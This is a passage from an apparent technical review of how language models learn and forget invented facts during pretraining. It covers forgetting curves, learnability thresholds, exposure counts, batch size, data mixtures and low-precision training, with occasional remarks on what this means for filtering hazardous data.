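Chang and colleagues used OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters, at checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They continued training on the original data but replaced a little of the text in certain batches with the invented passages. Forty of the passages appeared once. Another 40 appeared ten times as exact copies, 100 steps apart, and the last 40 followed the same schedule but were worded differently each time. After 1,000 steps, they stopped inserting passages and trained for 1,500 more.

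A fact seen once every hundred steps, or about 420 million tokens, would come up about 3,600 times in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, so these exposures were much closer together than those of a long-tail fact. The experiment's only evidence about long gaps is what the model forgot after the last exposure.

### What an exposure adds and how much remains

The effect of a batch takes several steps to appear in full, because the optimizer, the part of the training algorithm that changes the weights, averages over recent batches. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the highest log probability in the 50 steps after an exposure. They call the immediate gain effectivity. If ℓ is the log probability of the missing phrase, then

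effectivity = ℓ(peak after this exposure) − ℓ(just before this exposure).

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains after t more steps:

retainability(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)].

Suppose the log probability is −6 before the first exposure, −4 at the last peak and −5 later. Retainability is then 0.5, because the model has kept half of the gain in log probability. The corresponding probabilities are 0.25%, 1.8% and 0.67%, so the model has kept only about a quarter of the gain in probability.

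The log probability rose immediately after each exposure and soon began to fall. With exposures 100 steps apart, each rise usually started from a higher level than the last, so the gains accumulated. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects. The gain was largest for memorization, smaller for reworded sentences and smallest for sentences that combined several facts.

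To describe the forgetting, the researchers plotted average retainability against the logarithm of the time since the last peak. The points fell close to a straight line, with R² above 0.80 for memorization and semantic generalization and above 0.65 for compositional generalization. The line has the form

retainability(t₂) − retainability(t₁) ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂/t₁),

where a is the decay constant. For the seven-billion-parameter model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26, so each tenfold increase in time cost the model 14 to 26 percentage points of its peak gain. It lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. *FOREVER* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models trained on a series of new tasks, which forgot about seven times faster early on than later.

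Models forget partly because most optimizers shrink every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), which gradually erases the changes made by earlier training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), stronger weight decay made a model forget repeated test questions faster. But the model always forgot faster than weight decay alone would explain, and it forgot even without weight decay. Training on other text must therefore also undo some of the earlier changes.

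### Model size, training stage and wording

The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one when both used the same learning rate. Their decay constants were similar (0.15 to 0.26 for the smaller model's two later checkpoints), so the smaller model's disadvantage was mostly that it learned less from each exposure.

Effectivity, however, was no higher after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion, even when the researchers gave every checkpoint the same constant learning rate. They conclude that models trained on more data know more facts because they have seen each fact more often, not because they learn more from a single exposure.

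Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, trained OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts and inserted much the same invented passages, ten times each. Later checkpoints learned less from the passages and lost more of their earlier abilities. The researchers propose that a model comes to rely on a smaller part of its feed-forward layers, where it seems to store much of its factual knowledge, so new facts overwrite one another. When they boosted the less-used parts, the model learned more and forgot less.

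The two studies measured different things. Effectivity is the gain within 50 steps of an exposure, whereas Kim and colleagues tested the model after all the new training had ended. The switch to a new subject, at the same learning rate for every checkpoint, may also have hurt the later checkpoints more.

Very early in training, by contrast, more pretraining seems to help. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught models 23 groups of facts one after another and repeated the cycle many times. A model that started from random weights forgot each group as soon as it moved on to the next, however often the cycle repeated. Pretrained models gradually came to retain the facts, and longer pretraining made them better at it. Chang and colleagues also found that their smaller model behaved erratically at the earliest checkpoint. A straight line fitted most of its forgetting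 curves so poorly that they reported only one of its six decay constants. Christoph and colleagues saw a similar early improvement with Wikipedia facts. Later, more pretraining seems to bring little improvement and may even do harm.

Repeating the exact wording gave larger immediate gains than paraphrasing, but the model lost them faster, and by step 2,000 both groups of passages were at about the same level. When trained on paraphrases, the model also did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest that slower forgetting of varied text helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models.

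The evidence for this is mixed. The seven-billion-parameter model forgot paraphrases more slowly than copies, as measured by the decay constant, in seven of nine comparisons. The smaller model forgot paraphrases slightly faster in two of three comparisons at its middle checkpoint, and with smaller batches there was almost no difference. The copies and paraphrases also came from different passages, so differences between the facts may explain some of the gap.

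### From forgetting to a learnability threshold

If the line on the graph continues downward, it eventually reaches zero, meaning the log probability has returned to its level before the first exposure. Chang and colleagues estimated this point for each kind of test. For the larger model, the estimates range from 10^10.9 to 10^12.1 tokens, or about 72 billion to 1.1 trillion.

The learnability threshold follows from this. The model can build up knowledge of a fact only if it sees the fact again before completely forgetting the last exposure. If the gap is longer, it starts again from nothing each time, and no amount of further training will teach it the fact. The researchers offer this as an explanation for models' poor results on questions about rare facts, which don't come up often enough to accumulate.

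A gap of 100 billion tokens between exposures, which is near the estimate for exact copies, corresponds to 15 evenly spaced exposures in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens. The shortest estimated gap would require about 21 exposures, and the longest barely more than one. But real exposures aren't evenly spaced, and if 15 of them fell at random, a little over a third of the gaps would be longer than 100 billion tokens.

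A model that has seen a fact 15 times may still answer incorrectly. The table assumes that the gains from separate exposures add up, and that each gain fades linearly, with a decay constant of 0.25, reaching zero after 100 billion tokens. It shows how much of the gain from all earlier exposures would remain just before a new one, once that total has settled.

| Gap between exposures | Exposures in 1.5 trillion tokens | Gain left over, compared with that of one exposure |
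|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 15 | none |
| 50 billion tokens | 30 | 0.08 times |
| 10 billion tokens | 150 | 0.86 times |
| 1 billion tokens | 1,500 | 10.5 times |

In every row, the total stops growing once old gains disappear as fast as new ones arrive. Chang and colleagues expect the log probability of a common enough fact to rise until the model gives that fact as its answer. Under these assumptions, that happens only if exposures come much more often than the threshold requires. A fact that appears once every 50 billion tokens would technically be learnable, but the model would retain almost nothing of it between exposures. Chang and colleagues didn't test the model's written answers, so their experiment can't show how much accumulated gain is enough. Researchers have used invented biographies to measure more directly how many exposures a model needs to answer correctly.

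### How far the line goes beyond the data

The 1,500 steps after the insertions cover about 6.3 billion tokens, and the projected zero points for the larger model are 12 to 180 times further out. According to the fitted lines, the model still had 25% to 41% of its peak gain when the measurements stopped, so nobody saw it forget a passage completely.

Small changes in the slope would change the threshold a lot. At the middle checkpoint, the model would lose its memorization of the exact copies after about 105 billion tokens. If the loss slowed from 25 to 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in time after the last measurement, this would take about 210 billion tokens.

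The choice of curve matters even more. Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law, but they fit a logarithmic formula, which must eventually cross zero. If the true curve were a decaying power law, which never reaches zero, a small part of each gain would survive any gap, and there would be no sharp threshold. The measurements end too early to rule out a power law.

The researchers also warn that the real threshold may differ from these estimates, and may depend on how many related facts appear in the data and whether sources conflict. An invented government of Mars is close to the hardest case, because the model has never read anything about it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* supports this view. It reports that OLMo learned little about rarely mentioned entities, even when the new documents came from the same kind of data as its pretraining, and concludes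 that learning depends strongly on earlier exposure. A new detail about a familiar subject may therefore last longer than a detail about Zorgon.

### Smaller batches

Chang and colleagues also trained the larger model with batches one-sixteenth the normal size. This lowered the projected zero points to between 10^9.2 and 10^9.9 tokens.

| Model and batch | Loss per tenfold increase in time | Projected zero point |
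|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, normal batch | 14–26 percentage points | 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens |
| 1 billion parameters, normal batch (two later checkpoints) | 15–26 points | 13 to 135 billion tokens |
| 7 billion parameters, one-sixteenth batch | 24–32 points | 1.7 to 8.7 billion tokens |

In a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, the small-batch figures correspond to about 170 to 880 evenly spaced exposures, instead of 1 to 21. The researchers conclude that large batches reduce forgetting and let a model learn rarer facts.

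Much of the difference comes from measuring time in tokens rather than steps. With smaller batches, the same amount of text takes 16 times as many steps, and every step changes the weights. For memorization of exact copies at the middle checkpoint, the zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. In steps, it fell from about 25,000 to 10,800, a factor of only 2.3.

The comparison also differs somewhat from the one a developer would face. The researchers kept the learning rates meant for large batches, although developers usually lower the rate for smaller ones, and they restarted the optimizer without its record of recent batches. They tried only two batch sizes. The results show that a threshold in tokens can't carry over unchanged from one training run to another, but they don't provide a rule for converting it.

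### Later experiments with longer gaps

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, followed single exposures for much longer. To study whether anyone can tell if a model trained on a particular document, they repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a newer one-billion-parameter model. They replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks, mostly with scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from a question-and-answer site. The Allen Institute for AI had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without these replacements, so the researchers could compare the two at each checkpoint. They also paired similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert.

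After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the model kept 68% of the peak gain in a document's log probability. After 8 to 13 billion it kept 39%, and after 25 to 34 billion it kept 19%. These figures are too high because the first checkpoint came an average of about 500 steps after the insertion, when the true peak had already passed.

The gain again declines roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time. If this continued, the gain would disappear after about 80 billion tokens, which is within the range that Chang and colleagues projected for their smaller model. But the gain from documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps was still 21% of its measured peak at the end of training, roughly 45 billion tokens later, so the decline may have been levelling off. One possible reason is that the learning rate was falling to zero, so the last steps changed the weights too little to erase the remaining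 gain.

The falling learning rate also helps answer a question LMEnt left open, whether a late exposure counts for more than an early one. Early documents had a much larger immediate effect than late ones, but the additional training that followed them nearly cancelled this advantage, so by the end an early document had about as much effect as a late one. Banaei and colleagues point out that this result depends on the learning-rate schedule and might not hold in another run.

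They also inserted some papers up to 32 times. The gain rose nearly in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 per token for one exposure to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. With eight exposures in 50 billion tokens, the average gap is about 6 billion tokens, or 15 times the gap that Chang and colleagues used. This is good evidence that the effects of exposures several billion tokens apart add up. However, the evidence is about the exact text of long documents, and a model can get better at predicting a paper's wording without being able to state its findings.

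Among the matched documents, scientific papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that came from inserting a particular paper, because the model had trained on so many similar papers. Chang and colleagues inserted all 120 of their invented passages and describe no held-out set, so some of the gain they measured may come from the model getting used to GPT-4's way of writing about imaginary things. That part of the gain could fade at a different rate from the model's knowledge of the facts.

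Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, compared a much smaller model's loss on text from different points in its past training with its loss on new text. The model had 100 million parameters. Its advantage on a text it had seen was greatest about 150 million tokens after the model saw it and mostly disappeared between one and five billion. The curve was the same for checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens into training, which agrees with the finding that later checkpoints don't learn facts any better.

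Across the three studies, larger models seem to take longer to forget, from a few billion tokens at 100 million parameters to tens of billions of tokens at one billion parameters and perhaps hundreds of billions at seven billion. Zuo and colleagues expect larger models to forget more slowly, but they tested only one size. The studies used different data, batch sizes and measures of forgetting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

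In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, inserting texts about invented entities similar to those used by Chang and colleagues. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the likelihood the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear next, to keep the likelihood near a rising target. By the end of training, the model correctly answered 25% of the questions about these facts. It also showed the familiar jump in likelihood after a batch containing the facts, followed by substantial forgetting.

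In the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers and measured the effect on the model's accuracy rather than on log probabilities. Questions inserted four times, on average about 50 billion tokens apart, raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Questions inserted 144 times, about 1.5 billion tokens apart, raised it by 19 points. These results suggest that a few widely spaced exposures have little effect on what a model of this size can answer.

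### An earlier idea of a forgetting baseline

The view that models eventually forget completely differs from an earlier result in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022). Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and tested forgetting on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. They showed a model a held-out batch once, continued normal training, and measured the share of the batch's tokens that the model still ranked first. This share fell quickly and then levelled off at what they call a forgetting baseline, which was higher for larger models.

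The two results may be compatible. A model can use grammar and general knowledge to correctly predict many tokens in a text it has never seen, and the forgetting baseline includes these tokens. Retainability measures only the gain over the level before the first exposure. A model could therefore lose everything it had gained from a text and still have a forgetting baseline well above zero. Larger models also predict unseen text better, which could explain part of the baseline's increase with model size.

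Tirumala and colleagues' results on repetition are harder to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' account. Showing the batch several times in a row raised the baseline by an amount on the order of one percentage point, but spacing the repetitions out changed it by only about a tenth as much, whatever the gap. If gains accumulate between exposures, spaced repetition should have helped more. But they tested this only on their smallest model, which read the same small dataset dozens of times. Banaei and colleagues put billions of tokens of varied text between exposures, which is closer to ordinary pretraining.

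### Log probabilities and correct answers

A model can stop answering questions about a fact correctly long before the fact's log probability falls back to its starting level. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model a series of facts and examined the ones it had forgotten, meaning it could no longer answer any of the test questions about them. When training had repeated a single statement of each fact, the forgotten facts kept about 69% of their original gain in log probability. When the model answered questions about them incorrectly, it usually gave the newest fact it had learned.

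A model can also regain facts it seemed to have forgotten. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on new facts after pretraining. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the same training continued, and then declined again more slowly. Cao and colleagues had seen something similar in pretrained models early in their experiment, when facts that seemed forgotten came back after the model learned an unrelated group of facts.

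These experiments used long training on narrow sets of facts, which could hide old answers more than a normal mixture of text would. Still, a model that gives a developer a wrong answer about a hazardous fact may have kept much of what it learned, and further training might bring the right answer back.

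## Invented biographies shown a fixed number of times

Researchers have trained models from scratch on invented facts, mostly about people, to measure how many exposures a model needs before it answers correctly. They write all the text that states these facts, so they know how often each one appears in training. The reported counts range from fewer than ten exposures to about 1,000, partly because the experiments measure different things.

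### How many facts fit in a model

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. To write a biography, a program picks one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and puts the six sentences in random order. This allows about 11 trillion biographies per person, so the model almost never sees the same one twice.

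The program chooses the attributes at random, so the information they contain can be calculated exactly. Picking one of D equally likely options takes log₂ D bits. A date of birth has 67,200 options and takes 16.0 bits. One of 200 cities takes 7.6 bits, one of 300 universities 8.2, one of 100 subjects 6.6 and one of 263 employers 8.0. The city of work adds no bits because it follows from the employer. With one bit for a pronoun and about 12 for the name, each person takes about 60 bits, and 100,000 people take about 6 million.

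Allen-Zhu and Li then calculate the smallest number of bits a model must have stored to predict the biographies as accurately as it does. For example, a model that has narrowed someone's city of birth from 200 options to two equally likely ones has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. Dividing the total by the size of the model gives its capacity ratio:

capacity ratio = bits stored / number of parameters.

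After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. After 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

The 1,000 exposures in these results are what it takes to fill a model with about as many facts as it can hold. A model with room to spare may need far fewer to learn each fact. The researchers have to fill the model to reach a capacity ratio of 2. A model with 100 million parameters that knew everything about only 100,000 people would have a ratio of 0.06, because there would be nothing more to store. The ratio is also a total over all the facts, so it doesn't show how well the model knows any one of them.

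Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a real model stores rare knowledge, seen only 100 times, at 1 bit per parameter. But in their experiment the model saw every fact 100 times, whereas a real model sees rare facts alongside very common ones. When they added text with no useful knowledge to the training data, capacity at 100 exposures fell far below 1 bit per parameter.

The comparison of architectures also depended on the number of exposures. At 1,000 exposures, GPT-2 and Llama models stored about the same amount, but at 100, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as Llama. In Christoph and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia facts, however, Llama models learned from fewer sentences than GPT-2 models of similar size. The results may differ because Allen-Zhu and Li used an updated GPT-2 with a newer method of encoding word order.

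### The delay before a model learns about individuals

A model trained only on biographies learns nothing about particular people at first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model with 44 million parameters as it learned similar biographies. They kept five of the 25 templates for each attribute out of each person's training biographies, so they could test the model on sentences it had never seen about that person.

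The model first learned which answers were common. For instance, it predicted a city after "was born in", but its choice of city was no better than a guess by someone who had the list of cities and knew nothing about the person. Its performance then stayed at this level, sometimes for a large part of training, before it began to connect names with attributes.

This plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. With twice as many people, the model sees each of them half as often per step, so the number of exposures per person before learning begins stays roughly constant. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person.

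They also found that the model was learning how to recall facts during the plateau. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. To complete "James Frida Zhu was born in", it first combines the three parts of the name. Later layers use the full name to look up stored facts about him, and a final attention layer selects the city rather than another fact, such as his employer. Until these steps work, the training algorithm can't easily trace an error in the city back to the name, so the model learns slowly.

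To test this explanation, the researchers saved one model's attention patterns at different stages of training and made a second model use them from the start of its own training. The second model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the first model's plateau.

A large general-purpose model has presumably built this machinery already from ordinary text, so it wouldn't have the same delay with each new subject. Chang and colleagues saw log probabilities rise after the first exposure to an invented passage, which fits this view. Experiments that train a small model from scratch may therefore overstate how many exposures a large one needs. A filter that removes one subject would probably leave the machinery intact, because the model can build it from the remaining facts.

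The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, as happens in real text. The model could build the machinery from the people it saw most and then use it for everyone else. But after the plateau, showing everyone equally often worked better, because results on the people seen least lowered the average. The best results came from starting with a small group and then training on everyone.

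As soon as the model learned about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, though on average it was less confident about them than about the people it had seen. A filtered model could similarly give a fluent, specific answer to a hazardous question without having learned the fact, so researchers need to check whether such answers are right.

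### People seen between 1 and 256 times

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, directly measured how recall changes with the number of exposures. They divided invented people into nine equal groups and showed the model each person in the first group once, each in the second twice, and so on, doubling with each group up to 256 times. They chose names and attributes independently of the groups, so the frequent facts were no easier than the rare ones, whereas in real text they may be.

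Each exposure was a new biography with six sentences in random order, each using one of five templates. To test the model, the researchers took 200 people from each group and gave it the start of a sentence about each attribute, such as a name followed by "studied at". An answer counted as correct if its first token was right.

The first model had 28.7 million parameters and was trained on the biographies alone. It recalled about half the facts on average across the groups seen one, two, four and eight times. This supports the point that 1,000 exposures are needed to fill a model to capacity. At 60 bits per person, even the largest set in these experiments, 68,000 people, would take only about 4 million bits, while this model has room for 57 million at 2 bits per parameter.

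The researchers then mixed biographies of 20,000 people into FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and trained a model with 42.5 million parameters on one billion tokens of the combined text. This time the model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall accuracy passed 20% at about 10 exposures and 80% at about 100.

The web text increased the average gap between exposures, from about 8 million tokens to 125 million for a fact seen eight times. It also gave the model much more to learn, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more.

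The rise from 20% to 80% is much steeper than in studies of real facts. In the curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their best model, going from 50% to 60% takes more than six times as many Wikipedia sentences. Real facts vary in difficulty, and not every matching sentence states the fact, so averaging over many facts would flatten the curve. Individual facts may therefore have fairly sharp exposure thresholds even though the average rises gradually, which was one of the two possibilities the Wikipedia data left open.

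The test is lenient in some respects. A correct first token for a date of birth means only that the model got the month right. The prompts also use wording from the training data, and Lu and Zhang didn't test paraphrased questions. A stricter test could give a higher exposure threshold.

The exposures also came much closer together than they would in a large training run. One hundred exposures in a billion tokens are 10 million tokens apart on average, but in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens they would be 15 billion apart, giving the model more time to forget between them. But larger models seem to learn more from each exposure and forget more slowly. The range of 10 to 100 is good evidence about small models trained briefly, but it could be too high or too low for a large one.

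### The extra exposures that 4-bit training needs

This experiment mainly tested whether lower-precision arithmetic makes a model worse at learning rare facts. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but newer methods reduce computation by doing most of the multiplication with four bits. Lu and Zhang compared a 16-bit format with a software simulation of NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chip company Nvidia. They divided the number of exposures the 4-bit model needed to reach a given recall accuracy by the number the 16-bit model needed, then averaged this ratio over accuracy levels from 20% to 80%. If the 16-bit model reaches 50% after 20 exposures and the 4-bit model after 30, the ratio at that level is 1.5.

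| Training text | Increase in validation loss | Exposures needed, relative to 16-bit | Same ratio when both models are tested in 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies alone | 0.5% | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| Biographies in web text | 2% | 1.52 | 1.30 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the main ratios are 1.16 to 1.50 and 1.35 to 1.71. The last column shows that part of the difference, especially in web text, came from rounding errors during the test.

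Validation loss, the average loss on text held out from training, hardly reflects this difference in how well the models learn rare facts. In the biographies-only setting, half the tokens that state attributes describe people seen 256 times, and both models recall those attributes well. In the web-text setting, the held-out text contains no biographies. A developer therefore can't conclude from nearly identical losses that two models have learned the same rare facts.

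Rounding adds noise to the gradients, which the training algorithm uses to change each weight. The optimizer divides its steps by the typical size of recent gradients, which noise increases, so the steps get smaller. Noise also obscures some of the useful signal in each step. In an experiment with twice as much artificial noise as NVFP4 produces, this second effect caused about two thirds of the harm and persisted to the end of training. Raising the learning rate didn't remove the harm from either the artificial noise or NVFP4.

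In the web-text setting, a fact that needs 30 exposures with 16-bit training might need about 46 with 4-bit training. This difference is small compared with the tenfold range of exposures over which recall rises from 20% to 80%. The ratio was similar (1.30) for a model with 96.6 million parameters trained on biographies alone. That was the largest model tested, and Lu and Zhang leave open whether the ratio would be larger or smaller in commercial models.

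### Fictional facts in short, varied documents

Biographies all follow the same pattern, whereas facts in real text turn up in many kinds of writing. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, came closer to real text. They had language models invent 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks, and write 200 to 300 documents about each one. The documents include blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, are about 20 tokens long, and may imply the fact rather than state it. Each fact also has five multiple-choice questions with four options each.

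The researchers added these documents to the training text of a model with 360 million parameters, trained on about 7.2 billion tokens. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures, then more slowly, and levelled off near 1,000. In English, it rose from 34% with no exposures to 96%. The trend was similar in Arabic and Russian, though the accuracies differed.

The 34% is better than chance, so the model must have been able to rule out some wrong options without having seen the fact. Accuracy on a second set of facts, about fictional people with common names, began even higher, at 60%, and levelled off at around 87%. Gaber and colleagues suspect that the model knew of real people with the same names or that the generated questions were poor. A test of a filtered model can have the same problem, so it needs a baseline from a model that has never seen the facts.

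Accuracy stops improving after about 1,000 exposures, but the model learned many of the facts well before that. In a related run with equal amounts of English and Arabic text, a straight line fitted to the results gives 54% accuracy after 100 English exposures, and the researchers note that the line underestimates accuracy at that point. If the model could get 34% right without knowing the facts, 54% corresponds to knowing roughly three facts in ten.

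Gaber and colleagues see their curve as confirming the 1,000 exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li reported. The two figures are similar, but probably for different reasons. All 2,048 facts together contain far too little information to fill a model of this size, so a lack of capacity can't explain the slow rise. Some of the documents only hint at the fact, and even 1,000 exposures to every fact would make up less than 0.6% of the training tokens, compared with 7.2% for the biographies in web text.

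### Exposures in another language

The bilingual models also show whether a document in one language helps a model answer questions in another. Gaber and colleagues divided the facts into 16 groups and gave each group 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language, in every combination. They then fitted

accuracy = α + β₁ × (exposures in the language of the question) + β₂ × (exposures in the other language).

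The ratio β₂/β₁ measures how much a foreign exposure is worth compared with a native one. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic in the small model and 5.9% in a model with seven billion parameters. For English and Russian it was 1.9% in the small model. The true relationship is nonlinear, and an alternative formula that allows for this gave lower values for English and Arabic.

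The researchers argue that a major cause is that the languages use different tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the token used for each word piece. Knowledge didn't pass from one copy to the other, and a seven-billion-parameter model did no better.

This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' explanation that their model answered Arabic questions about rare facts by drawing on English. But well-known facts appear very often in English, and at 0.9%, 100,000 English exposures would be worth about 900 Arabic ones if the linear trend held that far.

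The figures suggest that if a filter missed Arabic documents containing 100 exposures to a fact, those exposures would help a 360-million-parameter model answer in English about as much as one English exposure, and a seven-billion-parameter model about as much as six. They would still have their full effect when a user asked in Arabic.

### Repeated statements and varied wording

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared a model's ability to state a fact with its ability to use it. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, which means they trained the already trained models further on a small set of texts. In one version, the texts repeated the same statement of a fact in two formats. In the other, they included 24 different examples, such as rewordings, questions with answers, consequences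 of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

One invented fact is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One test question is whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model passes lenient grading if its answer includes the melting behaviour, and strict grading if it also concludes that the container would melt.

Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples. Models trained on repeated statements could therefore often state a fact that they failed to apply. With longer training, and so more repetition, they still stated the fact well but didn't consistently get better at using it.

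The varied examples included some consequences of each fact, which might have given the model practice for the test. The researchers therefore tried 24 examples that only asked the model to state or reword the fact. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from the varied wording.

Experiments on biographies also suggest that variety matters. Zucchet and colleagues found that reordering the sentences was crucial for performance on unseen biographies, and that the model also needed some variety in wording. Gaber and colleagues report that earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li found five versions of a text were enough. Chang and colleagues, however, found only mixed evidence that models forget paraphrases more slowly than exact copies.

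O'Neill and colleagues saw a much larger difference in forgetting when they taught a model 20 facts one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts when it had learned from repeated statements, compared with 46% when it had learned from varied examples. To find out why, they taught one fact and then ten others, and changed the wording of the first fact independently of the wording of the later ones.

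| Wording of the first fact | Accuracy after ten repeated-statement facts | Accuracy after ten varied-example facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention depended almost entirely on how the model learned the later facts. Training repeatedly on the same few sentences seems to damage what the model already knows. In pretraining, the text that follows a fact is nearly always varied, so a fact that appeared only in identical copies might not fade as quickly as the 1% result suggests.

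What a model learns from the documents a filter misses depends on how varied their wording is, as well as on how many there are. A model might learn to recite a fact from 100 copies of a web page, but it would be more likely to apply the fact to a new problem if it had seen 100 independent descriptions. The copies could still be dangerous, because a user who needs only a particular quantity or temperature can get it from the model and work out how to apply it.

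## How model size and data mixture move the threshold

In Lu and Zhang's experiments, models needed more exposures to each fact when the training data also contained web text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied such mixtures systematically in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They found that a model can see a fact hundreds or even thousands of times without learning it if the fact makes up too small a share of the training text. The minimum share is smaller for larger models.

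### Two abrupt changes

The researchers wrote biographies of invented people, similar to the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used. They mixed these into FineWeb-Edu, the web text that Lu and Zhang also used, and trained models from scratch. The mixing ratio, r, is the share of training tokens that come from the biographies. Only the biographies repeat many times during training. To test a fact, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only the exact answer.

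The first experiment kept the mixing ratio fixed and varied the size of the model from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each model was trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then climbed quickly to more than 60%. This happened at every ratio from 0.1 to 0.4, and at higher ratios the jump came at a smaller size.

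They then kept the model at 70 million parameters and varied the ratio. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs. The exposure counts are approximate, based on the researchers' statement that a ratio of 0.1 means about 100 passes over the biographies.

| Mixing ratio | Exposures per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 300 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 350 | 27.5% |
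| 0.40 | 400 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 450 | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4%, so the model went from recalling almost none of the facts to recalling more than half while the number of exposures less than doubled. The jump was even sharper for a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million people, which scored near zero at a ratio of 0.3 (about 75 exposures) and 80% at a ratio of 0.4 (about 100).

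Longer training did not make up for a low ratio when Gu and colleagues tested it at 0.2. After 512 billion tokens, the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. The larger model had also learned almost nothing after about 200 exposures spread over 128 billion tokens, although 100 exposures in 32 billion tokens had been enough for 80% accuracy. Predicting whether a model will learn a fact therefore requires knowing how much other text it trained on, as well as how many times it saw the fact.

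Counting exposures per billion training tokens helps reconcile the results of different experiments. In Lu and Zhang's mixture, recall rose between 10 and 100 exposures, far fewer than in the table. But they trained on only one billion tokens, so their range is also 10 to 100 exposures per billion tokens. This overlaps with the table's range of about 6 to 14 per billion.

The jumps also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so they don't come only from the strict scoring. Similar jumps appeared when the rare material was a simple calculation, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The researchers repeated the ratio experiment on models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained them on only two billion and one billion tokens, respectively. These runs were too short to show where the threshold would be after normal pretraining.

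### Why a model with spare capacity can learn nothing

The attributes of 1.28 million people contain about 58 million bits of information, not counting the names. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model with 410 million parameters could hold about 820 million bits. That is far more than the biographies required, but the model still didn't learn them at a mixing ratio of 0.3.

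Gu and colleagues explain this by how training allocates a model's limited capacity. Web text contains far more information than any of these models can store, so it can fill a model's entire capacity. Training pushes a model to lower its average loss over all the text, so each bit of capacity is best used for whatever reduces that loss the most, much as someone packing a knapsack should take the items with the most value per kilogram.

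In a made-up example, a fact appears three times per billion tokens, and using one bit of capacity to store it reduces loss by three bits per billion tokens. If using that bit for web text would reduce loss by five bits instead, the model does better to use it there. Training twice as long doubles both reductions, so web text is still the better use, which would explain why 3,000 exposures didn't help.

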